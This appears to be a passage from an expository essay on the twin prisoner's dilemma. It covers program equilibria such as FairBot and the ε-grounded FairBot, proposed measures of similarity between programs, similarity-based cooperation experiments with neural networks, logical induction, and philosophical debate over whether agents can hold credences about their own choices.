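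The probability ε is set in the program's code, which anyone can read. It does not measure how likely Bob is to be a twin, and nothing Alice learns about him changes it. Two of these programs are certain to cooperate whether ε is 0.05 or 0.01.

A large ε would, however, invite exploitation. Suppose Bob submits a program that defects with probability x each time it runs. Alice's program copies one run of his unless it cooperates outright, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)x. Under Table B, Bob's expected payoff is then

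3 − (1 − 3ε)x − (1 − ε)x²

If ε is at most one third, any amount of defection lowers the player's payoff, so he does best to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports a limit of two thirds for a game that pays 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator.

The same note shows that these programs also cooperate with one another. For example, FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. If FairBot can prove that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates, and then its opponent certainly does too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if the opponent's cooperation is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. PrudentBot needs a small change before it cooperates too, because the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others.

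| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an extra space | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| ε-grounded FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate with probability ε |

### Three or more players

With three players, simulations can multiply faster than outright cooperation ends them. If each program simulates both of the others and ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average.

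Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everybody 3 and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only punish, by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may have been responding to a defection by player 3 further down the chain of simulations, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

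Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If it is the fourth, for example, the program simulates every player, including itself, with the first number removed from the list, then with the first two removed, and then with the first three removed. Each removal moves the number below ε closer to the front, and a program that finds it at the front acts without simulating anyone, so all the simulations end. They give the program a history of play that shows who defected first.

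With this shared list, the programs can sustain any jointly achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to through punishment. Without it, each player runs simulations on private random numbers. If one player defects only rarely, another may see the defection in simulation while a third doesn't, and the two may then fail to punish together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing program texts. They can still sustain full cooperation in the three-player game above.

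Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results, because they allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. Alice's program could cooperate 60% of the time if Bob's always cooperates, and always defect otherwise. Under Table B she would get 3.8 and he would get 1.8. Bob could not do better, since refusing would leave him with 1. Players who can read each other's code therefore still have to settle on one equilibrium among many, as they do with dependency equilibria.

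### Sharing code or predicting each other

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot follow different procedures, so a shared procedure cannot explain why they choose alike. Each one's choice depends on working out the other's. Before Barasz and colleagues published their proof, readers had argued about these two sources of correlation, a shared procedure and reasoning about the other agent, in the comments on Wei Dai's post about his updateless decision theory. In the revised version of the theory, an agent chooses a single rule for responding to every possible input. In McAllister's formal statement (*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011), the agent values a rule by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent adopts that rule. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", but he does not say exactly how it works.

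Dai's post was about an agent who has just been copied. One copy learns that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. The copies share their code but have different inputs, so copy 1 can't immediately infer from the code what copy 2 will do. Dai proposed choosing one rule that covers both numbers, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2".

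One reader argued that whether the players are identical matters less than whether each takes account of the other's reasoning about it. This would also cover players who differ. Dai replied that he couldn't yet see how mutual prediction could work at all, and asked how it would solve his problem. Another reader said that a correlation normally holds between two or more variables, and didn't know what "logical correlation" between instances of one agent was supposed to mean.

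FairBot answers Dai's doubt for the prisoner's dilemma, because two programs with different code can each prove that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves. It doesn't solve his problem of the numbered copies, where two outcomes are equally good. According to Barasz and colleagues, programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't resolve them. Shared code helps with the numbered copies because both can follow the same tie-breaking rule.

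### What the players still have to know

These methods require agents to be able to read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues consider the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their setting, and add that the computations might be impossibly long. Oesterheld expects that players usually won't see each other's full code and may have good reasons to keep it secret. He also studied players who see only a score for how similar they are to each other.

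A program without a proof might fall back on an estimate, but no equivalent of Löb's theorem would then pick out full cooperation. If two programs each cooperated exactly as often as they expected the other to, every frequency from 0 to 1 would be self-consistent. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher, by ε, than the one it assigns to its opponent's cooperation. Two NicerBots can push each other up to full cooperation, but NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets NicerBot's full cooperation and earns 3 + 2ε under Table B.

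Exchanging code also changes the problem because Bob's program reads Alice's. Her choice of program has a causal effect on what Bob's program does, unlike a twin's choice in a separate room. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit FairBot without rejecting anything Lewis said. Oesterheld distinguishes between which program a person should submit and what a program should do when others are reading and simulating it. The first question is less philosophical, he says, and how it bears on the second is not settled. CliqueBot simply follows its instructions, without weighing expected utilities.

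The person choosing a program still needs credences. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against every opponent, since for any program somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Suppose Alice is choosing between FairBot and PrudentBot. Against a program that always cooperates, PrudentBot earns her 5 and FairBot 3. But Bob might submit a program, mentioned by Oesterheld, that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Against that program, FairBot earns her 3 and PrudentBot 1. If she is worried about only these two opponents, she should submit PrudentBot when she thinks the first is more likely and FairBot when she thinks the second is.

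Oesterheld would decide whether to try to exploit an opposing program based on who wrote it. He imagines that about 30% of the programs in a tournament don't work as intended, which makes it worth trying to exploit them. He would be warier of a program that seems to cooperate unconditionally if its author has published on program equilibrium, because it may be part of a scheme that also tests how other programs treat it.

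## Measuring how similar two programs are

Alice could also use Bob's code to judge how closely his program resembles hers. Perhaps the correlation between their choices is just that resemblance, a fact about the two programs that an outsider could compute by watching them run. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider a proposal of this kind in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent would treat an exact copy of itself as fully under its "logical control", and its control over a similar agent would drop off sharply as the logical correlation decreased. They ask how this would work and leave the question open.

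How much the two programs can differ before Alice should defect depends on how fast control falls with each change. Suppose that control is the difference d, that each changed line of code halves it, and that Bob would certainly defect if his choice were not tied to Alice's. Under Table B, cooperating requires d above one third, so Alice can tolerate one changed line but not two. Under Table A, d only has to be above 0.001, so she can tolerate nine. The halving is invented for this example, and a real rate would have to come from some way of measuring similarity.

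### Comparing two runs

*Logical Correlation*, a blog post by niplav, proposes two such measures. It begins with an agent whose twin has a slightly longer fingernail, a difference that gives the agent no reason to stop cooperating. But another program might give the same output as the agent for completely different reasons, so that a small change in the input would make their outputs differ. A measure should therefore compare how programs produce their outputs as well as the outputs.

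The post models programs as Turing machines, simple computers that read and write one cell of a tape at a time. A program's trace is the series of tapes it leaves after each step, and the last tape is its output. Let h₀ be the difference between two programs' outputs, h₁ the difference between their tapes one step before each stops, h₂ the difference two steps before, and so on back to the start of the shorter run. The distance between the programs is then

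D = h₀ + 1 − exp(−(w·h₁ + w²·h₂ + w³·h₃ + …))

The discount w, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to tapes further from the output. As the traces diverge, the part after h₀ rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. A low D means a high logical correlation.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs each fill a blank tape of three cells with 1s, and 111 stands for cooperation. Alice's program starts at the left end and Bob's at the right. The table shows how many cells differ, with w set to 0.5.

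| Steps before the end | Alice's tape | Bob's tape | Cells that differ | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output) | 111 | 111 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 011 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 001 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 (start) | 000 | 000 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

The weighted differences between the traces add up to 1.5, so D = 0 + 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 0.78. An exact copy of Alice's program would be at distance 0. A program that matches Alice's until the last step but leaves the third cell at 0 outputs 110, so h₀ = 1 and D = 1, even though the rest of its trace is identical to hers. Any program with the same output as Alice's is closer to hers than any program with a different output.

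Niplav has doubts about this ranking. Suppose one program runs Alice's program and then flips every bit of the result, while another reaches her answer in an unrelated way. Alice's program seems to have far more control over the first program's output than over the second's, yet the formula puts the first program further from hers. Niplav accepts this for now.

The example also has a defect, which the post acknowledges. Bob's program is Alice's with left and right exchanged, so the two should be almost perfectly correlated, but their distance is most of the maximum possible for programs with equal outputs. Idle steps cause a similar problem. If Bob's program were a copy of Alice's that differed only in waiting one step before stopping, each of his tapes would be compared with the wrong one of hers, and D would be about 0.58. The post suggests an extra penalty for runs of unequal length, which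 would increase the distance further, although the wait is harmless.

D also does not always behave as a distance should, because two programs can be close to a third without being close to each other. This happens because the formula compares two runs only as far back as the shorter one goes. For example, a program that runs for one step and leaves the tape blank is at distance 0 from every longer program whose last two tapes are blank, even if those longer programs are at some distance from one another.

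A more basic difficulty is that whoever computes D has run both programs and already knows both choices. Suppose a go-between tells Alice only that D is 0.78. Any difference in output adds at least 1 to D, so she can infer that the outputs are the same, and therefore that p = 1 and r = 0. She would infer the same if D were 0.01. The comparison of traces, which was the reason for the formula, therefore doesn't affect how an evidential reasoner uses D.

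### Comparing what influences the output

Niplav's other formula is meant to capture which parts of a computation affect the result. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among players. Each player's share is the average difference they make by joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the cells of the tape at a given step, and a cell "joins" when its bit is flipped before the program continues. The result is one chosen bit of the output.

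Suppose two cells both contain 0. Alice's program is about to output 1 if both cells contain 1, and otherwise 0. Bob's is about to output whatever the first cell contains. If neither cell is flipped, both programs output 0. In Alice's program, flipping one cell changes nothing but flipping both changes the output, so each cell gets a credit of ½. In Bob's program, only the first cell affects the output, so it gets 1 and the second gets 0. The credits, (½, ½) and (1, 0), differ because the programs reach the same output in different ways.

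The formula compares these lists at each step and adds up the differences. To handle mirrored programs, it first rearranges the cells of one tape to match the other as closely as possible, and keeps the same rearrangement for every step. As before, it converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, then adds 1 if the chosen output bits differ.

Flipping a cell and letting the program continue is an ordinary experiment that shows how an output depends on something. Unlike FDT, it doesn't require anyone to suppose a mathematical falsehood. But flipping a cell in Alice's machine doesn't affect Bob's. The formula compares a dependence inside Alice's machine with one inside Bob's, and does not determine whether Bob's choice would differ if Alice's did.

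Niplav isn't satisfied with the formula either. If rearrangements carry no penalty, some very different programs look alike, but penalizing complicated rearrangements would make mirrored programs look less similar, because they need many swaps. The formula also rates two programs as very different if they work in much the same way but one computes the left half of its output first and the other the right half. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of combinations of flipped cells doubles with each extra cell. With 30 cells, there are more than a billion combinations for every step.

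### Measures from computer science

Computer scientists already compare programs for other purposes, such as finding copied code. *PrograMet*, a poster on designing a similarity metric, uses the example of dead code, meaning lines that never run. Adding dead code to a program changes its text but not its behavior. The poster therefore adds together two scores, one for the structure of the code and one for the outputs and traces over all inputs in some range. Somebody has to choose how much each score counts, and a programmer looking for copied code may reasonably choose differently from Alice.

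According to *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025), the similarity of two algorithms is uncomputable in general, and competing notions of similarity make the practical question less clear. The paper proposes describing programs by features such as their use of memory and the operations they perform, which is enough to group programs by type and detect near-duplicates. This may not be the right kind of similarity for a prisoner's dilemma, because two copies of a long program that differ only in whether the last line is "cooperate" or "defect" are near-duplicates by most standards but make opposite choices.

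One could instead require bisimilarity, which holds when each of two systems can match every step the other takes. Niplav wanted a measure with degrees, and rejects bisimilarity because it either holds or doesn't. Defenders of FDT might see that as an advantage, since they want a relation of this kind, but it would again leave near-twins unclassified.

### Mutual information

Niplav finds mutual information a more attractive candidate. It measures how much learning one thing reveals about another. Applying it would mean starting both programs on many different tapes, recording what each does, and calculating how much one program's history reveals about the other's. Niplav grants that this may be the right definition, but objects that it takes a great many runs and needs inputs that can vary. The second requirement is a serious problem because two perfect twins with no input each have only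 one possible history, so neither history carries any information about the other and the measure is zero.

An agent's own uncertainty can supply the missing variation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealized agents that have beliefs about their own behavior as well as the rest of the world. They define a "degree of functional similarity" between an agent's policy and its environment, which may contain other agents. To calculate it, they divide the agent's credence in that policy and that environment together by the product of its credences in each separately, then take the logarithm of the result.

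In a single game without inputs, a policy is just a choice, so the definition applies directly to Alice's credences. After learning that one training algorithm produced both programs, she gave 0.45 each to CC and DD and 0.05 each to CD and DC. For CC the ratio is 0.45/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.8, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.85 bits. For CD the ratio is 0.2, and its logarithm is −2.32 bits. The average logarithm over all four worlds, weighted by her credences, is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the two choices.

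This number is computed from credences, so it is consistent with the view that correlation is a credence. Meulemans and colleagues say that it depends on the agent's prior beliefs. They add in a footnote that it measures how far beliefs about the agent and its environment are coupled, which need not have anything to do with resemblance. Their reason for such beliefs is that a world with two similar agents takes fewer words to describe than a world with two unrelated ones. They prove that a standard kind of prior, which favors simple worlds, always makes the average positive. But their agent chooses by conditioning on its own act, as EDT recommends, so it uses the equivalents of p and r rather than the average.

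The average doesn't distinguish a twin from an opposite. If Alice instead gives 0.45 to each mixed world and 0.05 to each matching one, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, but p is now 0.1 and r is 0.9. Under Table B, cooperating is then worth 0.3 and defecting 4.6, whereas with the original credences cooperating was worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

### Opposites and contracts

A reader of *Logical Correlation* raised an objection to niplav's formulas about programs that make opposite choices. Statistical correlation can be positive, negative or zero, and negating one variable reverses the sign. D is a distance, so its lowest value means that two programs are the same, and higher values mean only that they are less alike. It therefore gives similar values to a program that reliably does the opposite of Alice's and to an unrelated program that happens to give the other answer. Alice can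 predict the opposite program perfectly from her own choice, but she learns nothing from it about the unrelated one.

Another reader objected to the talk of control because, in this reader's view, programs almost never control each other. They coordinate by both following a third computation, which the reader called a contract, and social norms are contracts of this kind. The relevant test is then whether both programs contain the shared computation and obey it. Alice's and Bob's programs could be in different languages, run for different lengths of time and have nothing in common except a subroutine that makes the decision. Their traces would be very different, but both choices would depend on the same output, which is the dependence that FDT looks for.

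A measure could perhaps compare only the parts of the two programs that affect the decision. One comment suggests extracting the programs' logic as something like causal graphs and comparing those, an option the post also mentions. But identifying the relevant parts already requires knowing what each choice depends on.

### Players who see only one number

A similarity score can be useful without being a correlation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two people each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy sees one number for how different the two policies are, possibly with random error, and then chooses. It can't read the other policy's code. A mediator might supply the number, or the policies might be able to tell that they came from the same code base.

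In the main example, a policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If Alice submits a threshold of 0.5 and Bob submits 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so Alice's policy cooperates with probability 0.25 and Bob's with probability 0.5.

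If Alice and Bob both submit a threshold of 1, both policies are certain to cooperate. If Alice lowers her threshold by a small amount x, her policy defects with probability 2x, because her threshold is lower and the gap is larger. Bob's policy defects with probability x, because of the gap alone. In the version of Table B where defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, Alice gains 2x from her own defections and loses 3x from Bob's, so she does better to leave her threshold at 1.

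Under Table B itself, the same change gains her roughly 4x and still loses her 3x, so full cooperation is not stable. If both players use the same threshold, the highest one that neither wants to lower is two thirds, and each policy then cooperates two thirds of the time. Even with the same policies, measure and error, how much cooperation the measure can support depends on the payoffs.

The main theorem is that, for games in general, an outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. Players who see only a single number can therefore reach every outcome they could reach with full access to each other's code, even if that number can only be 0 or 1. The proof uses a measure that is 0 when both players submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise. If one player deviates, the other punishes them.

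A measure like that may have little to do with similarity. For example, the theorem allows an equilibrium in which Alice always cooperates and Bob does so only two thirds of the time. The measure in the proof assigns a difference of 0 to their two unlike policies and a difference of 1 to Alice's policy and its own copy. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove another result for measures that treat the players symmetrically, give the lowest values to copies, and reveal little about a policy when the value is high. If the game is also symmetric and defecting always gains the same amount, as in Table A, then the best equilibria pay both players equally. Otherwise, the player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

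The threshold game also shows that players with identical policies can make independent choices. Suppose both players submit a threshold of 0.3, which is another equilibrium when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4. The policies are identical, so the gap is 0. Each player cooperates with probability 0.3, depending on its own random error, so the choices are independent. For someone who knows both thresholds, p and r are both 0.3 and d is 0.

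### Teaching networks to use the number

Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder prisoner's dilemma for neural networks to test whether learning systems could reach such equilibria. Each player's action is a mathematical function, which counts as more cooperative the closer it is to one target function and the further it is from another. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. They measured the difference between the two networks as the average distance between the networks' responses to sampled inputs, plus an error.

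The networks took turns adjusting to do better against each other's current policy. In all 26 runs that began with random networks, at least one player ended below −5, and the players generally settled on mutual defection. This is unsurprising because cooperating with similar policies helps a player only if the other player's policy already does the same.

In 28 further runs, each network first trained to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After this stage, every network cooperated at low values of the difference and moved towards defection at higher ones. The two networks in each pair then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs usually ended up nearly equal.

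The runs show that cooperation with copies can partly survive selfish adjustment. They don't show that selfish adjustment produces it, because the early training had already taught the networks to cooperate with copies. The networks cooperated almost fully at the start of the second stage but soon cooperated less. Training against random networks also prepares a network poorly for a trained opponent that defects, and the researchers warn that the method may produce policies that cooperate with opponents too unlike themselves.

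### From a distance to p and r

The threshold policies take the similarity measure as an input and act on it, without ever estimating a probability. The people who submit the policies face an ordinary strategic problem, as players who exchange code do. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze the game from those people's position, and so deliberately avoid the question of how an agent already facing its twin should reason.

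If that agent follows EDT, it has to compare 3p with 1 + 4r. Suppose Alice learns only that Bob's program is at a distance of 0.5 from hers, on a scale where 0 is a copy and 1 is an unrelated program that matches her choice half the time. To turn the distance, x, into a chance of a match, she could use 1 − x/2 or 1/(1 + x). Both fall steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.67. The threshold for cooperating under Table B is about 0.71, so Alice should cooperate if she uses the first rule and defect if she uses the second.

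Nothing in the measurement favors either rule. The scale is a convention, since multiplying every distance by ten would leave the comparison between programs unchanged, but a credence of 0.75 can't be multiplied by ten because credences can't exceed 1. Both rules also assume that Bob is as likely to match a defection as to match cooperation. Without that assumption, Alice needs a separate probability for each case, and the distance gives her only one number. If records existed, she could check how often earlier pairs at the same distance had made the same choice. The distance would then be evidence about Bob, as the depth of the loops in his program was, and she would still have to decide how much it should change her credences.

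## Whether an agent can have probabilities for its own and its twin's output

Alice's credences about the four worlds concern the outputs of two programs. She has read both programs in full, so ordinary probability theory requires her to be certain of their outputs. One of the programs is also her own, and some philosophers deny that anyone can have a credence about a choice they are still making. If either objection succeeds, an evidentialist cannot derive p and r from credences about the four worlds.

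### Logical omniscience

By the axioms of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the sense that 1 + 1 = 2 cannot be true while the other claim is false. So if Bob's program outputs C, the axioms require Alice to be as sure of this as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if the program would take a century to run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the point with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, anyone who obeys the axioms must already be certain of it. The paper contrasts uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss that determines a computer's input. Thinking alone can settle the digit but not the coin toss.

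A reasoner who met this requirement would be logically omniscient, meaning she would know every consequence of what she knows. If both programs output C, an omniscient Alice would be certain of CC. Then r would be undefined, and her credences would contain no correlation that distinguished a twin from a stranger. An evidentialist who wants to describe twins that know each other's code therefore needs a weaker standard for credences than the usual axioms.

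Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem at least to I. J. Good, who in 1950 also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman formalized the idea that the beliefs a reasoner would reach after unlimited thought should be logically consistent. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about implications until the reasoner has proved the implication. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle what credences the reasoner should have before the proof. Alice needs credences only before the proof, because once she has proved what Bob's program outputs, she has nothing left to estimate.

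### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is their partial solution. Each sentence in a formal language, such as "Bob's program outputs C", has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems day by day, while traders buy and sell at the current prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if, roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

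The criterion relaxes an older argument for the probability axioms, which is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics could always win money from a limited reasoner by betting on theorems, so the criterion protects the reasoner only from bookmakers who use efficient strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It simulates the traders, limits what each can lose, pools their trades and searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

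The prices are guaranteed to become logically consistent in the limit. Long before that, they reflect patterns that efficient traders can detect. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If two claims about a program's output exclude each other, their prices eventually add up to no more than about a dollar, even before anyone can run the program. The market's prices for claims about its own current prices also become accurate.

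Joint credences come from the same market. As the blog post *Market Logic I* explains, traders can bet on any combination of sentences that uses "and", "or" and "not". One share therefore pays if Alice's and Bob's programs both output C, and each of the other three worlds has its own share. The four prices serve as credences in the four worlds, and p and r can be calculated from them by division.

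The guarantees concern long series of claims, so imagine an endless series of pairs of programs in which Bob's program is a copy of Alice's with a different comment at the top, which doesn't affect what it does. At first the market prices each of the four worlds at 25 cents. A trader who notices that such pairs always match can sell one CD share and one DC share for 50 cents in total and never have to pay out. If the prices stayed the same, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. So CD and DC must fall towards zero, while CC and DD can each settle near 50 cents if the outputs themselves are hard to predict. Then p approaches 1 and r approaches 0, although the prices still don't show whether any given pair will cooperate. If the programs differed in more important ways and 90% of pairs matched, with no pattern that an efficient trader could find, the price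 of a match would approach 90 cents.

Logical induction answers the objection that credences about two known programs are incoherent. It is less helpful to an agent that plays its twin only once, because the criterion allows traders to make limited profits and so permits bad prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is not a method for making decisions.

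### Outputs that never occur

Difficulties arise when an agent uses such prices to choose. Suppose Alice plays a long series of games under Table B, each against a perfect twin, and has always defected so far. The market comes to price her defection as almost certain, so the prices of CC and CD both fall towards zero. Her p is the price of CC divided by the sum of the prices of CC and CD. The table shows two sets of prices that the market might have reached on the same day.

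| | CC | CD | "Alice cooperates" | p | Cooperating (3p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | $0.0009 | $0.0001 | $0.001 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Market 2 | $0.0001 | $0.0009 | $0.001 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Defecting is worth about 1 to Alice in both markets, because her twin Bob defects whenever she does, so r is close to 0. With Market 1's prices, she will cooperate in the next game and find that Bob does too. With Market 2's prices, she will keep defecting. A trader in Market 2 who knows that p should be 1 can offer a bet that Bob will cooperate, to be called off if Alice defects, but she always defects, so the trader always gets the stake back. The ratio of the prices of CC and CD can stay wrong forever, as long as both prices shrink fast enough to limit the total that anyone can earn from them.

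If Alice overestimates an act, she performs it and corrects her estimate, but if she underestimates it, she avoids it and never learns of her error. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for agents in general. An agent that dogmatically believes any departure from its current policy would bring a terrible reward will never gather the data that could correct this belief.

One remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent act at random now and then. Suppose that in 2% of games a coin toss decides what Alice does. She then cooperates at least 1% of the time, so bets conditional on her cooperation sometimes pay out, and traders with accurate views can profit from a bad price. However, she sometimes takes an act she considers worse, and she must keep doing so for the correction to continue. In some games a single exploratory act could be disastrous.

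Exploration creates a further problem for twins, because what they learn depends on whether they share a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob normally cooperate but explore with separate coins. When Alice's coin makes her defect, Bob still cooperates 99% of the time, so the market's estimate of r becomes 0.99. Defecting then looks worth 4.96 and cooperating 2.97, so she switches to defecting, and Bob does the same for the same reason. After that, when her coin makes her cooperate, Bob almost always defects. Cooperating is now worth 0.03 and defecting 1.04, so both keep defecting. If they explore with a shared coin, p is 1 and r is 0, and they keep cooperating, losing an average of 0.02 per game.

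Alice wants to know what Bob does when their common procedure leads to defection. Separate coins therefore measure the wrong thing, because they show what Bob does when chance makes her defect. The same difficulty appeared when Yudkowsky and Soares used a cosmic ray to give a rejected act a small probability.

An agent can also keep its conditional credences defined without exploring if its beliefs never rule out any act. Meulemans and colleagues call this property a "grain of uncertainty". An agent has it if, for example, it gives some credence to a world in which everything happens at random. The property ensures that r is defined, but not that it is sensible. If the random world were the only one in which Alice defected, her r would be 0.5 whoever Bob was.

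### Credences about one's own choice

Alice needs a credence about her own output as well as Bob's. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), Isaac Levi argues that she should not have a credence about her own output while she is deciding. Suppose she prefers cooperating to defecting, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she cooperates. She can buy the ticket and cooperate, so she gains at any price below $1. If her credence in an event is the highest price she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, then her credence that she will cooperate is 1. Levi takes this as absolute certainty, and he holds that an act the agent is certain not to perform is not one of her options. Defecting is then not an option, so she has nothing to decide. The same argument applies to any choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an available act.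 Levi avoids this result by denying that deliberating agents should have credences about which option they will choose.

Spohn argued in 1977 that such credences are useless in deciding, though his later dependency equilibria use joint distributions over both players' acts. Levi agrees that the credences are useless but doesn't claim that having them is incoherent in itself. His argument explicitly assumes that a credence is a betting price.

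Wlodek Rabinowicz questions this step in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Alice's willingness to buy the ticket *and* cooperate doesn't show what she would pay for the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she would cooperate after paying the full dollar, she should refuse, since the best she could do is break even. Levi replies that she can have no such doubt if she controls both acts. He allows that she may have credences about her choice when she is only predicting it.

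Levi's reply concedes too much, because the ticket gives Alice a reason to cooperate that she didn't have before. The price she would pay measures what she can bring about once the ticket is on sale, which may differ from how likely she thought cooperation was without it. James Joyce likewise objects that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects Levi's thesis altogether and suggests many theoretical roles for credences about one's options. He argues that if rational agents lacked such credences whenever they deliberated, this would be a problem for the usual ratio formula for conditional credence.

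Even if Levi is right, an evidentialist can still evaluate acts by the probabilities of consequences given each act, which Levi accepts. He objects to Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential theory, which gives every act an unconditional probability. The values 3p and 1 + 4r don't depend on Alice's credence about what she will do, so she can take p and r as basic, as Spohn did with Popper measures. But she can't calculate them from credences in the four worlds, because her credences in CC and CD would add up to a credence that she will cooperate, which Levi says she can't have.

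Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem requires such a forbidden calculation, because its usual statement gives the probability of the choice given the prediction, while the agent needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. Something similar can happen with twins. Suppose Alice knows only that players cooperate 90% of the time if their partner cooperates and 10% of the time if the partner defects. To find p, she also needs her credence c that Bob cooperates. If c is 0.5, then p is 0.9, but if c is 0.1, then p is 0.5. Each value of c also implies a probability that she herself cooperates, 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. A less drastic conclusion is that Alice needs evidence that bears directly on p and r.

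Other philosophers think that credences about one's own acts are harmless. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes one who agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". According to this reply, one can avoid the fallacy without giving up the credences, as long as an act's probability doesn't enter into its own expected utility. EDT meets this condition, because p and r can stay the same while Alice becomes more inclined to cooperate. CDT doesn't clearly meet it, because the causal value of both acts rises with that inclination, although defecting still has the higher value.

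Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Levi's thesis holds if credences are whatever bets reveal, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed, and fails if "credence" means more than that. Joyce rejects the thesis but defends what he calls evidential autonomy, which lets a deliberating agent set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. According to the paper, evidential autonomy and Levi's thesis are effectively the same claim. Under either, Alice can still ask what Bob would probably do given each of her acts.

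### The tickle defence

Even if Alice can have p and r, they might be equal once she accounts for what she knows about herself. Evidentialists suggested this to explain why EDT doesn't imply that the smoker with the cancer gene should quit. Suppose the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire that they can feel. A smoker who notices this desire, or "tickle", already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no more. If her chance of cancer is now 80% whether or not she smokes, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8, so EDT implies that she should smoke.

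The same reasoning can remove a correlation between near-twins. If the school that Alice and Bob share influenced them only through an inclination they can feel, Alice could learn from her own inclination whether the school was strict or lax. As before, she then defects.

It doesn't work in the same way for perfect twins, who share the procedure that leads from their motives to a choice. Suppose Alice knows all her own desires and beliefs, and therefore all of Bob's, but hasn't yet worked out what they lead to. Bob will choose whatever she chooses, so p is still 1 and r is still 0. As she gets closer to a decision, she becomes more confident of one act, but she still gives no credence to the mixed worlds, so p and r don't change. If she finally becomes certain that she will cooperate, the ratio formula no longer defines r. Knowing herself better never makes p and r equal, as they would be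 if Bob were a stranger.

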